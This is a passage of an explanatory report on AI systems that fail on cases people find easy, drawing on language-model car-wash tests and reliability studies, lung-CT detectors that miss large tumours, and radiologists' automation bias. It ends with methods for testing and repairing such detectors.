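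Nobody seems to have published a test of a newer fix in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether current Go programs still have the weakness.

### Questions that people find easy

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found a less extreme version of this problem in language models. They tested several families of models on questions that ranged from trivial to very hard. They estimated each question's difficulty for people from features such as the number of digits to carry in an addition, and calibrated the estimates using human participants.

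Questions that were easier for people were generally easier for the models too. But users could not count on the larger, more heavily trained models to make no mistakes at any level of difficulty, even the easiest. Older models often avoided answering, while newer ones usually gave an answer that looked sensible, even when it was wrong. Making models more willing to answer therefore turned some non-answers into errors.

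Researcher José Hernández-Orallo was concerned that people expect models to fail on tasks that look hard, according to Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*. A user who expects this will check the model's answers on hard tasks but trust its answers on easy ones.

These findings are about models that are now outdated. Zhou and colleagues later collected examples of similar errors from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, but those models are also more than two years old.

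### Should you walk to the car wash?

A well-known everyday question from 2026 is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash your car. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that a Mastodon user put the question to four chat assistants in February, and all four recommended walking.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Five models were right every time and 33 were never right. Overall, 106 of the 530 answers were correct (20%). Some correct answers had absurd reasons. For example, two models from Perplexity argued that driving pollutes less than producing the food needed to replace the calories burned by walking.

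Wunderlich's company also had 10,000 people answer the question, and only 71.5% chose to drive. Some probably clicked without thinking, but a question that more than a quarter of people get wrong is barely an obvious case.

The surrounding instructions can also change the result. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a version with the car wash 100 metres away. With only a short instruction to reason in a fixed structure, the model was right in all 20 runs, and every answer mentioned that the car had to be there. When the researchers put the same instruction inside two longer prompts like those used in real products, the model was right in none of 20 runs with one and six of 20 with the other.

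### Right answers without the right reason

A model could also answer "drive" just because it tends to choose the more cautious option. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 100 pairs of questions. In one question of each pair, an unstated condition rules out the convenient option, and in the other, a small edit removes that condition. For instance, replacing a couch with a lamp lets a person carry the object by hand. A model that takes the condition into account should change its answer.

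The table shows how often people and five of the ten models chose the less convenient option, which is the right answer in the first column and the wrong one in the second.

| | Condition applies | Condition removed |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

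Testing only questions where the condition applies doesn't measure how often a model applies it when it shouldn't. Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first of the ten models on such a test, but it ranks fourth when both versions count equally. The human figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which most raters agreed.

Most models did well overall but were weaker when something had to be physically present, as in the car-wash question. Across all ten models, 73% of answers to such questions were correct, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of condition. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models correctly chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

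Li and colleagues also measured how seven open models weigh the distance. They calculated a score for each question:

score = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

A positive score means that the model favours walking. The researchers varied the distance from 10 m to 100 km, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model treated the car's presence as essential, its car-wash score would be negative at every distance and would not depend on distance at all. Instead, the scores for both trips fell in much the same way as distance grew, with the car-wash scores lower by a roughly constant amount:

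car-wash score ≈ coffee-shop score − constant

Six of the seven models favoured walking to a car wash 100 m away and switched to driving only between 200 m and 3 km. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, but mainly because its preference for walking was already weak. Its score for a coffee shop 10 m away was only +0.9. Changing the destination to a car wash lowered its scores by about 2.5, to roughly −1.6 at 10 m, which made "drive" about five times as likely as "walk" (e^1.6 ≈ 5). The model's answer was correct, but distance still influenced it.

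A model can also identify the problem with a request and still go along with it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 questions that ask for help with an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and include numbers to prompt a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to go along with the plan in 54.8% of cases. GLM-5.1 did so in 27% of cases, and in a further 44% it identified the problem but helped with the plan anyway.

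Wu and colleagues conclude that models have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it. Their evidence comes from asking about the relevant fact again, without the distracting task. But they did this only when the model had already noticed the problem, so the result is weak evidence about cases where it noticed nothing. They also selected questions that made a strong model fail, so the 54.8% doesn't measure how often models give bad everyday advice.

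### What the models of late 2026 still get wrong

Language models now do well on some tests they used to do poorly on. On SimpleBench, a set of everyday trick questions, nine people averaged 83.7%, and the best model in late 2025 scored 76.4%. Tabbit reports scores of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. With so few people tested, those scores are roughly equal to the human average.

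Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, according to OpenAI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that once a leading model works out the rules of a game, it generally needs about as many moves as a person.

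It is unclear whether the newest models still get the car-wash question wrong. Li and colleagues used versions available in July 2026, which do not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. A correct answer from a newer model would also prove little, because the question is now famous and is probably in the training data.

The best evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of 544 elementary questions in 136 groups of four closely related ones. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but they averaged only 85.8% on the measure that requires a model to be right consistently across a whole group. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

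The lower figures show how a small error rate affects someone who needs every answer to be right. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), so the drop is not evidence of an additional weakness.

About 73% of the wrong answers involved seeing rather than reasoning. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text. One example asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Both depend on small details, so neither is an example of a model missing something large.

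Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had failed, and they wanted questions on which a failure would be shocking. GPT-6.2 Astra was not one of those five models, so the selection does not fully explain its errors. Its error rate would still probably be lower on a random set of elementary questions.

These failures still contrast sharply with what the models can do. Kelly and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove for well over a century. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work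 out what the user wanted, though this is one writer's impression rather than a measured failure rate.

### Is an easy question like a large tumour?

An easy question is only partly comparable to a large, obvious tumour. People find both easy, but the tumour also has a size that anyone can measure in millimetres, and a question has no equivalent. How easy a question is depends on who answers it, so researchers have to test people to measure it.

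The cases also differ in whether the missed information is in the input. A mass on a scan is in the input, and so is a shape hidden in a picture, but the car-wash question leaves out the decisive fact, so the model has to supply it from general knowledge. Larger patches or preset boxes might help software find the mass, but no similar change would help a language model take the car into account.

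The Go case is closer to the lung scans, because the whole ring of stones is on the board and is often large. But the evidence suggests that Go programs fail because the ring's shape is unfamiliar, rather than because of its size.

| Failure | Is the missed thing in the input? | Evidence that people find it easy | How the cases came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung mass | Yes | One radiologist found all 20, another missed at least one | Hospital patients with known or suspected cancer |
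| Ring in Go | Yes | Amateurs beat the adversary | A program searched for a weakness |
| Car-wash question | No | 71.5% of 10,000 people answered correctly | It spread online because models failed |
| *Humanity's First Exam* | Yes, for the questions about pictures | The researchers chose questions that need no expertise | The researchers kept questions that a model had failed |

These examples are good evidence that we can't reliably predict where an AI system will fail from how hard people find a case. They don't show that the failures share a cause, and their failure rates are not comparable. The lung studies are small, but the researchers did not pick patients because the software had missed their tumours, so they are a better guide to how often a hospital might see such a miss.

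Go offers better evidence about repairs because researchers could attack each repaired program again, and the repairs were only partial. A lung detector that finds every mass added to its training set might similarly miss one with a slightly different shape. But tumours do not adapt to the software as an adversary does, so a partial repair could help much more in a hospital than it did in Go.

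## Do people miss obvious things too, and would they catch the software's misses?

People do miss large, obvious things, mostly when they are looking for something else. A radiologist reading a chest scan should still be good at catching a large lung tumour that software misses, because it is the kind of thing they are looking for. But in small experiments, when radiologists could see the software's results, they reported fewer of the cancers it had missed than when they worked alone.

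### A gorilla in a lung scan

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 missed it, although an eye tracker showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) report in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of such experiments, that none of 25 people without medical training noticed it either.

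Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something else. The gorilla comes from an older experiment in which people watched a video and counted how often a team passed a ball. About half of them didn't notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

A later study showed anaesthetists and trainees a chest X-ray in an online survey, with a gorilla's head placed inside the shadow of the heart. Only 34 of 699 (4.9%) reported it. The share who noticed it was probably higher, because the survey asked only for comments on the case, and some people may have seen the gorilla without mentioning it.

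Radiologists also have no medical reason to look for gorillas. According to the University of Utah, Williams, Drew and colleagues wanted to know whether radiologists would miss an abnormality that could plausibly appear on a CT scan. They asked 50 radiologists to look for lung nodules in seven chest scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the 50, 33 missed the breast mass and 15 missed the lymph nodes. Neither years of experience nor the number of chest scans they read each week predicted who would notice.

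Hults and colleagues suggest that more radiologists missed the breast mass because they were searching inside the chest wall and the mass lay outside it. Hults and colleagues also point out that a radiologist who noticed one of the two abnormalities might then have looked for others, so the experiment does not show how often radiologists would miss either one on its own.

Attention does not explain every miss. In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, radiologists read abdominal scans after hearing that the patients were donating either a liver or a kidney. They searched that organ more thoroughly but were not significantly better at finding abnormalities there. On average, they found only 44% of the abnormalities in the two organs.

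### Why a person and a detector miss the same thing

A person who misses something through inattention can usually see it once someone points it out. To confirm that participants can see the object, researchers often end these experiments with a trial in which looking for it is the only task. Instructions matter in hospitals too. In one study that Hults and colleagues describe, specialists doing a routine reading of brain scans missed the lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60.

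Such instructions don't work on a lung detector. If it never learned to recognise masses, it will normally miss a mass again when rerun on the same scan, and the developers have to change its training or design.

Vision-language models are closer to people in this respect, because users can tell them what to look for. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports a test of four models on 12 images, most of them X-rays, with a shape such as a disc or a star added. When the researchers asked the models to count the pairs of ribs, two OpenAI models never mentioned the disc, and the best of the four mentioned it 70% of the time. When they asked the models to describe everything in the image, the models mentioned it 67% to 96% of the time. GPT-4o never mentioned the star when asked to count ribs but nearly always did when asked to describe everything.

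These models could therefore detect the shapes, but whether they reported them depended on the instruction. They may have left the shapes out because nobody asked about them, rather than because they failed to detect them. With people, psychologists can check which happened by asking them afterwards what they saw. Either way, a user who asked only about ribs would not have learned about the disc.

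The comparison between people and lung detectors holds fairly well where both limit the area they search. Radiologists looking for nodules overlooked a breast mass outside the chest wall, and lung software ignores anything outside its organ mask. The eye-tracking results also have a rough parallel in software, since a tumour can fall within a network's receptive field and still get a low score.

The gorilla experiment is a much looser comparison for a tumour in the lung itself. A radiologist searching for nodules has every reason to report a mass, so missing one would not count as inattentional blindness under Hults and colleagues' definition. The experiment therefore does not show that radiologists would overlook a lung tumour 5 cm across. In the Watanabe study, one radiologist found every mass, while one of the products missed nearly half.

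People also vary more in what they miss. A second copy of the same software would normally miss whatever the first copy missed, but a second radiologist would have had about a one-in-six chance of catching the gorilla, since four of the 24 noticed it.

### Why different errors help

A radiologist can improve on software that is more accurate overall. In Knowable Magazine, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz gives the example of a hypothetical tool that finds 95% of lung nodules, compared with 90% for radiologists. The radiologists would still find some of the 5% that the tool missed. How many depends on how far their errors overlap:

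share missed by both = share the software misses × share of those that the radiologist also misses

If the software misses 5% of nodules, the radiologist misses 10%, and their errors are independent, the two together miss 5% × 10% = 0.5%. If the radiologist misses half of the nodules that the software misses, the two together miss 2.5%. If the radiologist misses all of them, the two together miss 5%, the same as the software alone.

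People can be wrong on many of the same cases that the software gets wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) covers 5,264 readings in which pathologists examined lung tissue with help from AI. The software's diagnosis was wrong in 120 of these readings, and in at least 81 of those (68%), the pathologist had already made an error without the software. Across all the readings, the published figures imply that pathologists were wrong without help at most 18% of the time.

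Large, obvious tumours should be different, because they are, by definition, easy for people to spot. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 97% of large tumours and the software finds half. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.5 × 0.03 = 1.5%. This holds only if the radiologist searches as carefully, and trusts their own findings as much, when the software has marked nothing as when working alone.

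### Good and poor advice on chest X-rays

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated results and discount evidence against them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have long observed it in fields such as aviation, where people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. The size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable for mistakes.

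*Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving X-ray readers either good or poor software. Thirty readers, 20 chest radiologists and 10 still in training, first read 120 chest X-rays without help. Half of the X-rays came from patients with lung cancer, who had 63 cancers in total. The researchers then divided the readers into two equally accurate groups. Each group read the same X-rays again with a different AI model, without knowing that there were two. The poorer model had been trained on only 10% of the data.

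RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023) gives each model's results for easy, intermediate and difficult cancers. The totals in the first two rows below are calculated from those results. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | Good model | Poor model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the model found | 49 of 63 (78%) | 36 of 63 (57%) |
| Easy cancers the model found | 25 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
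| Readers' AUC without the model | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Readers' AUC with the model | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Readings changed to follow the model | 224 of 334 (67%) | 229 of 386 (59%) |

The last row presumably counts only readings where the reader and the model had disagreed, since each group made about 1,800 readings in total. Readers deferred to the poor model nearly as often as to the good one. Their AUC did not change, so the helpful and harmful changes must have roughly cancelled out.

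One of the harmful changes involved a large tumour. A radiologist with 17 years of experience correctly marked a mass in the upper right lung of a 65-year-old man, but withdrew the finding after the poor model classified the X-ray as normal. A CT scan showed a 3 cm mass, which proved to be cancer.

In the opposite case, a radiologist with 16 years of experience initially judged another man's X-ray to be normal. The good model marked a possible cancer low in the right lung, with 89% confidence, and the radiologist accepted the finding. This tumour was 6.8 cm across, more than twice as wide as the other, so software can also help people catch large tumours they have missed. RSNA published the two cases as illustrations, and they do not show how often either kind of change occurred.

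Readers also trusted the good model too little. With its help, they found 63% of the cancers, up from 53%, but the model alone had found 78%. They must have rejected many correct marks, though they also raised fewer false alarms. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who oversees AI at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that a silly mistake can lead radiologists to dismiss an otherwise reliable tool.

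Readers changed their minds somewhat more often for the more accurate model, so high accuracy creates a problem of its own. If a detector correctly marks one tiny nodule after another, a radiologist has good reason to trust it with nodules. That record doesn't show whether it can find masses, but the radiologist may also trust it when it marks nothing on a scan that contains one.

### When the software marks nothing

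In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years of experience, to read 60 mammograms while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Six weeks later, the ten readers read the same mammograms again with Lunit's software. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed.

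The median reader found 71% of these cancers (ten of the 14) without the software, but 39% (between five and six) with it. The readers could therefore find most of these cancers on their own, though many may not have been large or obvious.

The drop may not be entirely due to automation bias. The set also included 14 normal mammograms on which the software had made false marks. Readers correctly judged 39% of these to be normal in the second round, when they could see the marks, up from 21% in the first. They may have become more reluctant to send women for further tests, which would also lower the number of cancers they found. Everyone read without the software first, and no group repeated the test without it, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

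For cancers that the software missed, eye tracking showed that readers' eyes paused on the image 0.44 times per second with the software and 0.47 times without it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane uses the gaze results to explain the drop in sensitivity. This seems too strong, because a 6% fall in the rate of pauses is small beside a fall of nearly half in the share of cancers found. Readers may have looked at some of the cancers and then decided that they were harmless because the software had not marked them. But an average over the whole mammogram could hide a larger change near the cancer.

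The software also did much worse in this test than it usually does, because the test was designed so that the software missed 14 of the 40 cancers. Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the study used only one company's product and that the readers had little experience working with AI. With more experience, they might learn where the software is weak or come to trust it more.

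An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found that experience in reading mammograms helps but does not remove the problem. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed that the scores came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

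| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between readers' characteristics and their accuracy with AI. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results disagree, but neither suggests that long experience is enough protection against the software's errors.

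### Help that narrows attention

Software may also cause misses by drawing attention elsewhere. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports a test on mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. Radiologists were more accurate with AI. They also spent more time on the areas it marked and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This is efficient if the software marks the right areas, but it leaves less time to find anything the software missed.

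Surgical guidance systems can have a similar effect. In one experiment that Hults and colleagues review, medical students and junior doctors searched for a swollen blood vessel in a model head. Guidance from computer images made them faster and more precise. But only 14 of the 40 people with guidance noticed a surgical clip that should not have been there, compared with nine of the ten without guidance. In another experiment, surgeons watched a video of an operation, and adding computer graphics made no substantial difference to what they noticed. They were not operating any equipment, so they may have had more attention to spare.

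### When the help is worth the harm

Even with automation bias, software can help far more often than it harms. In the lung tissue study, pathologists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477 readings after seeing the software's result, and abandoned a right diagnosis for the software's wrong one in only 12. The harm was small mainly because the software was wrong in only 2.3% of readings. The pathologists were not especially good at resisting bad advice. Of the 120 diagnoses they made in cases where the software was wrong, at most 39 could have been right at first, so they gave up at least 31% of the diagnoses they had right.

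The balance depends on how often the software is right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading medical images, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If p is the share of cases in which the software is right, the average effect is:

change in accuracy = 13.4p − 4.8(1 − p)

Advice improves accuracy on average when more than about 26% of it is correct. For the students in the study, who gained 13.0 points from good advice and lost 9.6 from bad advice, the threshold is about 42%. Software could therefore be wrong often and still improve accuracy overall.

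It could also make people worse at a particular kind of case. The Basel algorithm found only 8.8% of T4 lung tumours. If its users responded to it as the participants in this study did, their accuracy on such tumours would fall by about 3 points:

13.4 × 0.088 − 4.8 × 0.912 ≈ −3.2

The true effect could be smaller, because radiologists may be less willing to give up an obvious finding than a doubtful one. It could also be larger, because radiologists who already find nearly every T4 tumour have little to gain when the software is right. Such a loss would be easy to overlook if the software helped with small nodules, which are far more common.

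Results from practice are more encouraging but inconclusive. AuntMinnie describes a trial by Hwang and colleagues in which radiologists read lung CT scans with or without AI. They found nodules in 52.9% of examinations with AI and 32.6% without it. Reading took slightly longer with AI, 187 seconds per examination against 172, though that difference could be due to chance. The software does not seem to have made radiologists hurry. But no patient in either group received a diagnosis of lung cancer during about seven months of follow-up, so the trial could not measure whether radiologists caught tumours that the software missed.

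## How can these failures be found and prevented?

Developers first have to test a detector on enough large cases to measure how often it misses them. They can then add a separate detector for large objects or train on a wider range of sizes. Newer methods are designed to detect unknown weaknesses or flag unfamiliar scans, but nobody seems to have tested them on missed lung masses.

### Testing by size and type

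Developers should report how many cases of each size a test included and how many the software found. For lung CT, the size bands could be under 10 mm, 10 to 30 mm, 30 to 50 mm, 50 to 70 mm and over 70 mm. Splitting each band by contact with the lung lining would help, since the Basel study could not fully separate the effect of contact from the effect of size. Developers should also record which stage lost each missed tumour, because retraining the detection network will not recover a tumour that the organ mask removed.

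*Performance of computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in low-dose CT* already reported results by nodule volume when it compared a Siemens program with double reading. However, its reference list, like the one in the Fukumoto study, left out nodules that both the software and the readers had missed. A good test set needs another source of true cases, such as later scans or surgery.

It also needs enough of them. Suppose a detector finds all n masses in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible, the 95% one-sided limit:

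p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The Watanabe study included 20 masses, and for n = 20, p is about 14%. A detector that finds all 20 masses in a test could therefore still miss about one in seven overall. The table shows how many masses a test needs to lower this limit to 10%, 5% or 1%.

| Masses missed in the test | Limit of 10% | Limit of 5% | Limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
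| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These are minimums, and a good detector can fail such a small test. One that misses only 2% of masses would miss at least one of 59 about 70% of the time. Developers should plan for a larger test and fix its size in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good makes the limit invalid.

Ordinary collections of scans contain few masses. Finding 59 would take about 300 hospital patients at the rate in the Watanabe study, or about 11,000 people at the rate in the German screening trial. Some combinations of features are rarer still. At most eight of the 80 T4 tumours in Basel were clear of the lung lining, so collecting 59 of that kind would require at least 590 T4 tumours. Developers will have to search patient records for such cases, preferably at several hospitals.

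### A separate detector for large nodules

If a test shows that a system misses objects of certain sizes, one remedy is to build a detector for those sizes. Setio, Gelderblom and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Detection of Large Pulmonary Nodules in Thoracic CT Images*, noted that existing systems were very good at finding small nodules but often failed on the much rarer large ones. They gave no figures for those failures. Their colleague Bram van Ginneken blamed training sets that contained only small nodules, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Large-nodule lung CAD shows high accuracy* (2015). He thought the problem might not seem serious while radiologists also read every scan, but would be "devastating" if software read the scans first.

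Their system looks for solid nodules over 10 mm and works in five steps:

1. It outlines the lungs and rolls a virtual ball along the outline to fill the dents left by nodules on the wall.
2. It makes everything outside the lungs as dark as air, so that a nodule on the wall looks like one surrounded by lung.
3. It keeps only dense tissue, then repeatedly shaves the surface off each shape and restores it. Thin structures such as blood vessels disappear in the process.
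4. It discards candidates smaller than 268 mm³ or larger than 33,524 mm³, equivalent to spheres 8 mm and 40 mm across.
5. It measures nine features of each candidate's brightness and shape. A support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, then decides which candidates are nodules.

*Automatic detection of large pulmonary solid nodules in thoracic CT images* (2015) describes the researchers' improved version, which uses 24 features. Both tests used nodules from the LIDC-IDRI database.

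| Version | Large nodules | Found at 1 false positive per scan | Found at a looser setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 208 | 176 (84.6%) | 199 (95.7%) at 7.5 false positives per scan |
| 2015 | 238 | 224 (94.1%) | 234 (98.3%) at 4 false positives per scan |

The versions ran on different selections of scans, so the extra features may not explain the whole improvement.

Much of the benefit came from repairing the lung outline. AuntMinnieEurope reports that sensitivity was 86% with an ordinary outline and more than 95% with one repaired by the rolling ball. A developer who saw only the 86% might have collected more training examples, even though the main problem was the outline.

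The size limit in the fourth step would still exclude many of the tumours that the Basel algorithm missed. Raising the limit would be easy, but the ball might not fill a dent 80 mm wide, and the classifier would need examples of masses.

Adding a specialised detector is not always worthwhile. The LUNA16 competition used a version of the large-nodule detector to propose candidates, and Setio and colleagues tested it with four other general or specialised programs. Two of those programs together found 91.8% of the 1,186 nodules, and adding the large-nodule detector raised this to 94.4%. All four together found 98.3%. Adding the large-nodule detector to them did not change that figure but produced about 25 more candidates per scan for later stages to reject. The final combined system was unlikely to miss the larger nodules, though again none of the targets was a mass.

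### Widening the training range

Training one network on more sizes avoids the need for a second detector. The clearest measured gain comes from Jansson and Lindeberg's digit experiment. Training an ordinary network on sizes 1 to 4, instead of size 1 alone, nearly doubled its accuracy across that range and barely reduced its accuracy on smaller digits. Lung scans are much harder than digits, and a similar gain in detecting masses is plausible but unproven.

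Developers often resize training images at random, but usually only slightly. One network in LUNA16 trained on nodules enlarged or shrunk by up to 10%, which makes a 30 mm nodule at most 33 mm. Turning that 30 mm nodule into an 80 mm tumour would mean enlarging it about 2.7 times, which would also magnify the blur and noise. The result would still be a smooth nodule, without the chest wall invasion or collapsed lung that can accompany a real mass.

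Synthetic tumours could include those features. At a 2026 conference, the radiologist Martin Willemink, who co-founded a company that supplies medical images, warned that synthetic data can fill gaps but may introduce new biases (AuntMinnieEurope, *When AI and radiologists miss the same thing*, 2026). For example, a network might learn to recognise traces that the drawing software leaves around each synthetic tumour. It would then get an excellent score on synthetic tumours even if it missed real ones, so the test set should contain only real tumours.

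Real examples of advanced cancer are available. Rangnekar, Nadkarni and colleagues trained four models to outline lung tumours using 317 public scans of stage III and IV cancers (*Quantifying uncertainty in lung cancer segmentation with foundation models*, 2024). Not all of these tumours were large, because stage depends on spread as well as size, but the collection is a better starting point for detecting masses than screening scans are.

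The same study roughly indicates whether training on advanced cancers harms performance on earlier ones. The researchers scored detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of marks that are right with the share of tumours found. The four models scored 0.48 to 0.60 on 140 patients with stage I or II cancer and 0.35 to 0.64 on 21 patients with stage II to IV. Three of the four did better on the earlier cancers. The results show no sign of a large harm, but the researchers did not train a comparison model on early cancers, and the second group is very small.

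Another option is to analyse each scan at several scales. The best individual system for filtering candidates in LUNA16 used three networks, each of which received a different-sized patch of tissue around the candidate. Its average sensitivity was 0.908. A second team scored 0.872 with a similar set of three networks, and a system with one patch size scored 0.854. The three scales may have helped, but other design choices mattered too.

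Developers could also run an existing detector on shrunken copies of the scan, which would bring large tumours within the range of sizes it was trained on. But this could produce more false marks. If the detector made one on each of three copies, the scan could end up with three. Shrunken structures such as the heart might also start to look like nodules.

### Looking for weak spots nobody has listed

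Testing by size works only when somebody has recorded size and thought to check it. Many images lack records of even the patient's age or the type of scanner. CAPRA, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Metadata*, estimates this missing information from the images themselves:

1. The developer chooses features to check, such as age, sex or image quality, and trains a network to estimate each one from the image.
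2. A small set of images with full records provides a check on these estimates. The developer adjusts the probabilities so that, for instance, about 70% of the images with a 70% estimated chance of poor quality really have it.
3. The developer compares the medical model's accuracy across the estimated groups.
4. A weight for each feature indicates where to concentrate further training:

weight = (reliability of the estimate × gap in accuracy) / (sum of these products over all features)

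A feature gets a high weight only if the network can estimate it well and the medical model's accuracy varies with it. In photographs of the eye, the network estimated image quality most reliably, but age got the highest weight because accuracy differed most between age groups, by 18.2 percentage points. For skin lesions, accuracy differed most between parts of the body, by 50.3 points.

The estimated groups matched the most important recorded feature for 83% of the eye photographs, 82% of the skin images and 71% of the chest X-rays. Li and colleagues also used CAPRA to retrain models with five existing methods on the three kinds of image. Accuracy for the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but fell from 77.7% to 74.5% for the strongest chest X-ray model.

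CAPRA can check only the features a developer has chosen, so it can find unrecorded subgroups but not completely unexpected ones. Tumour size would also be hard to estimate, because a network that had never trained on masses might fail to recognise one, as the detector did, and put the scan in the wrong group.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) describes a different method, which groups X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail they contain and doesn't require a list of features. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to narrow. The method averages the strength of the waves at each width to get a curve for each image, and groups images whose curves have similar shapes. It pools groups of fewer than ten images as outliers.

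The researchers trained networks to recognise three chest conditions on X-rays from one hospital and tested them on three collections from elsewhere. In the US National Institutes of Health's collection, the network that detected fluid around the lung had an AUC of 0.835 overall but only 0.645 in the worst group. When the researchers divided the same X-rays by age, sex or direction of view, no group scored below 0.824.

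The worst of many small groups can look bad by chance. To check for this, Halimi and colleagues compared their groups with random ones of the same sizes. AUC varied more between the real groups, in some cases nearly twice as much, so chance does not explain the whole pattern. The networks did worse than average on outlier images in seven of the nine combinations of condition and collection, but better in the other two.

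The method is probably better at revealing blur, noise or unusual image processing than missed tumours, because its curve describes the whole picture and a tumour may occupy only a small part of it. The researchers also could not readily explain the weak groups by visible or demographic differences, so a developer would know which images were risky but not what to change. Both methods still require some images with correct diagnoses to measure accuracy within a group.

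### Warnings about unfamiliar scans

No test set includes every kind of case, so developers may also want software to warn users when a scan is unlike its training data. The model's confidence can't reliably trigger this warning. Rangnekar and colleagues ran their four models on 120 scans of patients who had blood clots in the lungs but no cancer. The most confident model still marked a median of 5.7 cm³ of nonexistent tumour per scan.

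In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) added a separate check to one of these models. After the model marks a possible tumour, the check cuts out several 128 mm-wide blocks around it. For each block, it collects 1,488 measurements of the model's internal activity and passes them to a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. The forest uses each block to estimate whether the scan resembles the lung cancer scans the model was built for, and the check averages these estimates.

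The forest learns from examples of both familiar and unfamiliar scans, and 20 of each were enough for good results. The researchers tested it on 140 lung cancer scans and 1,916 unfamiliar ones. The cut-off in the table lets 95% of the lung cancer scans through without a warning, and the last two columns show how many unfamiliar scans also get through.

| Unfamiliar scans | AUC | No warning | No warning if this kind was absent from the forest's training |
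|---|---|---|---|
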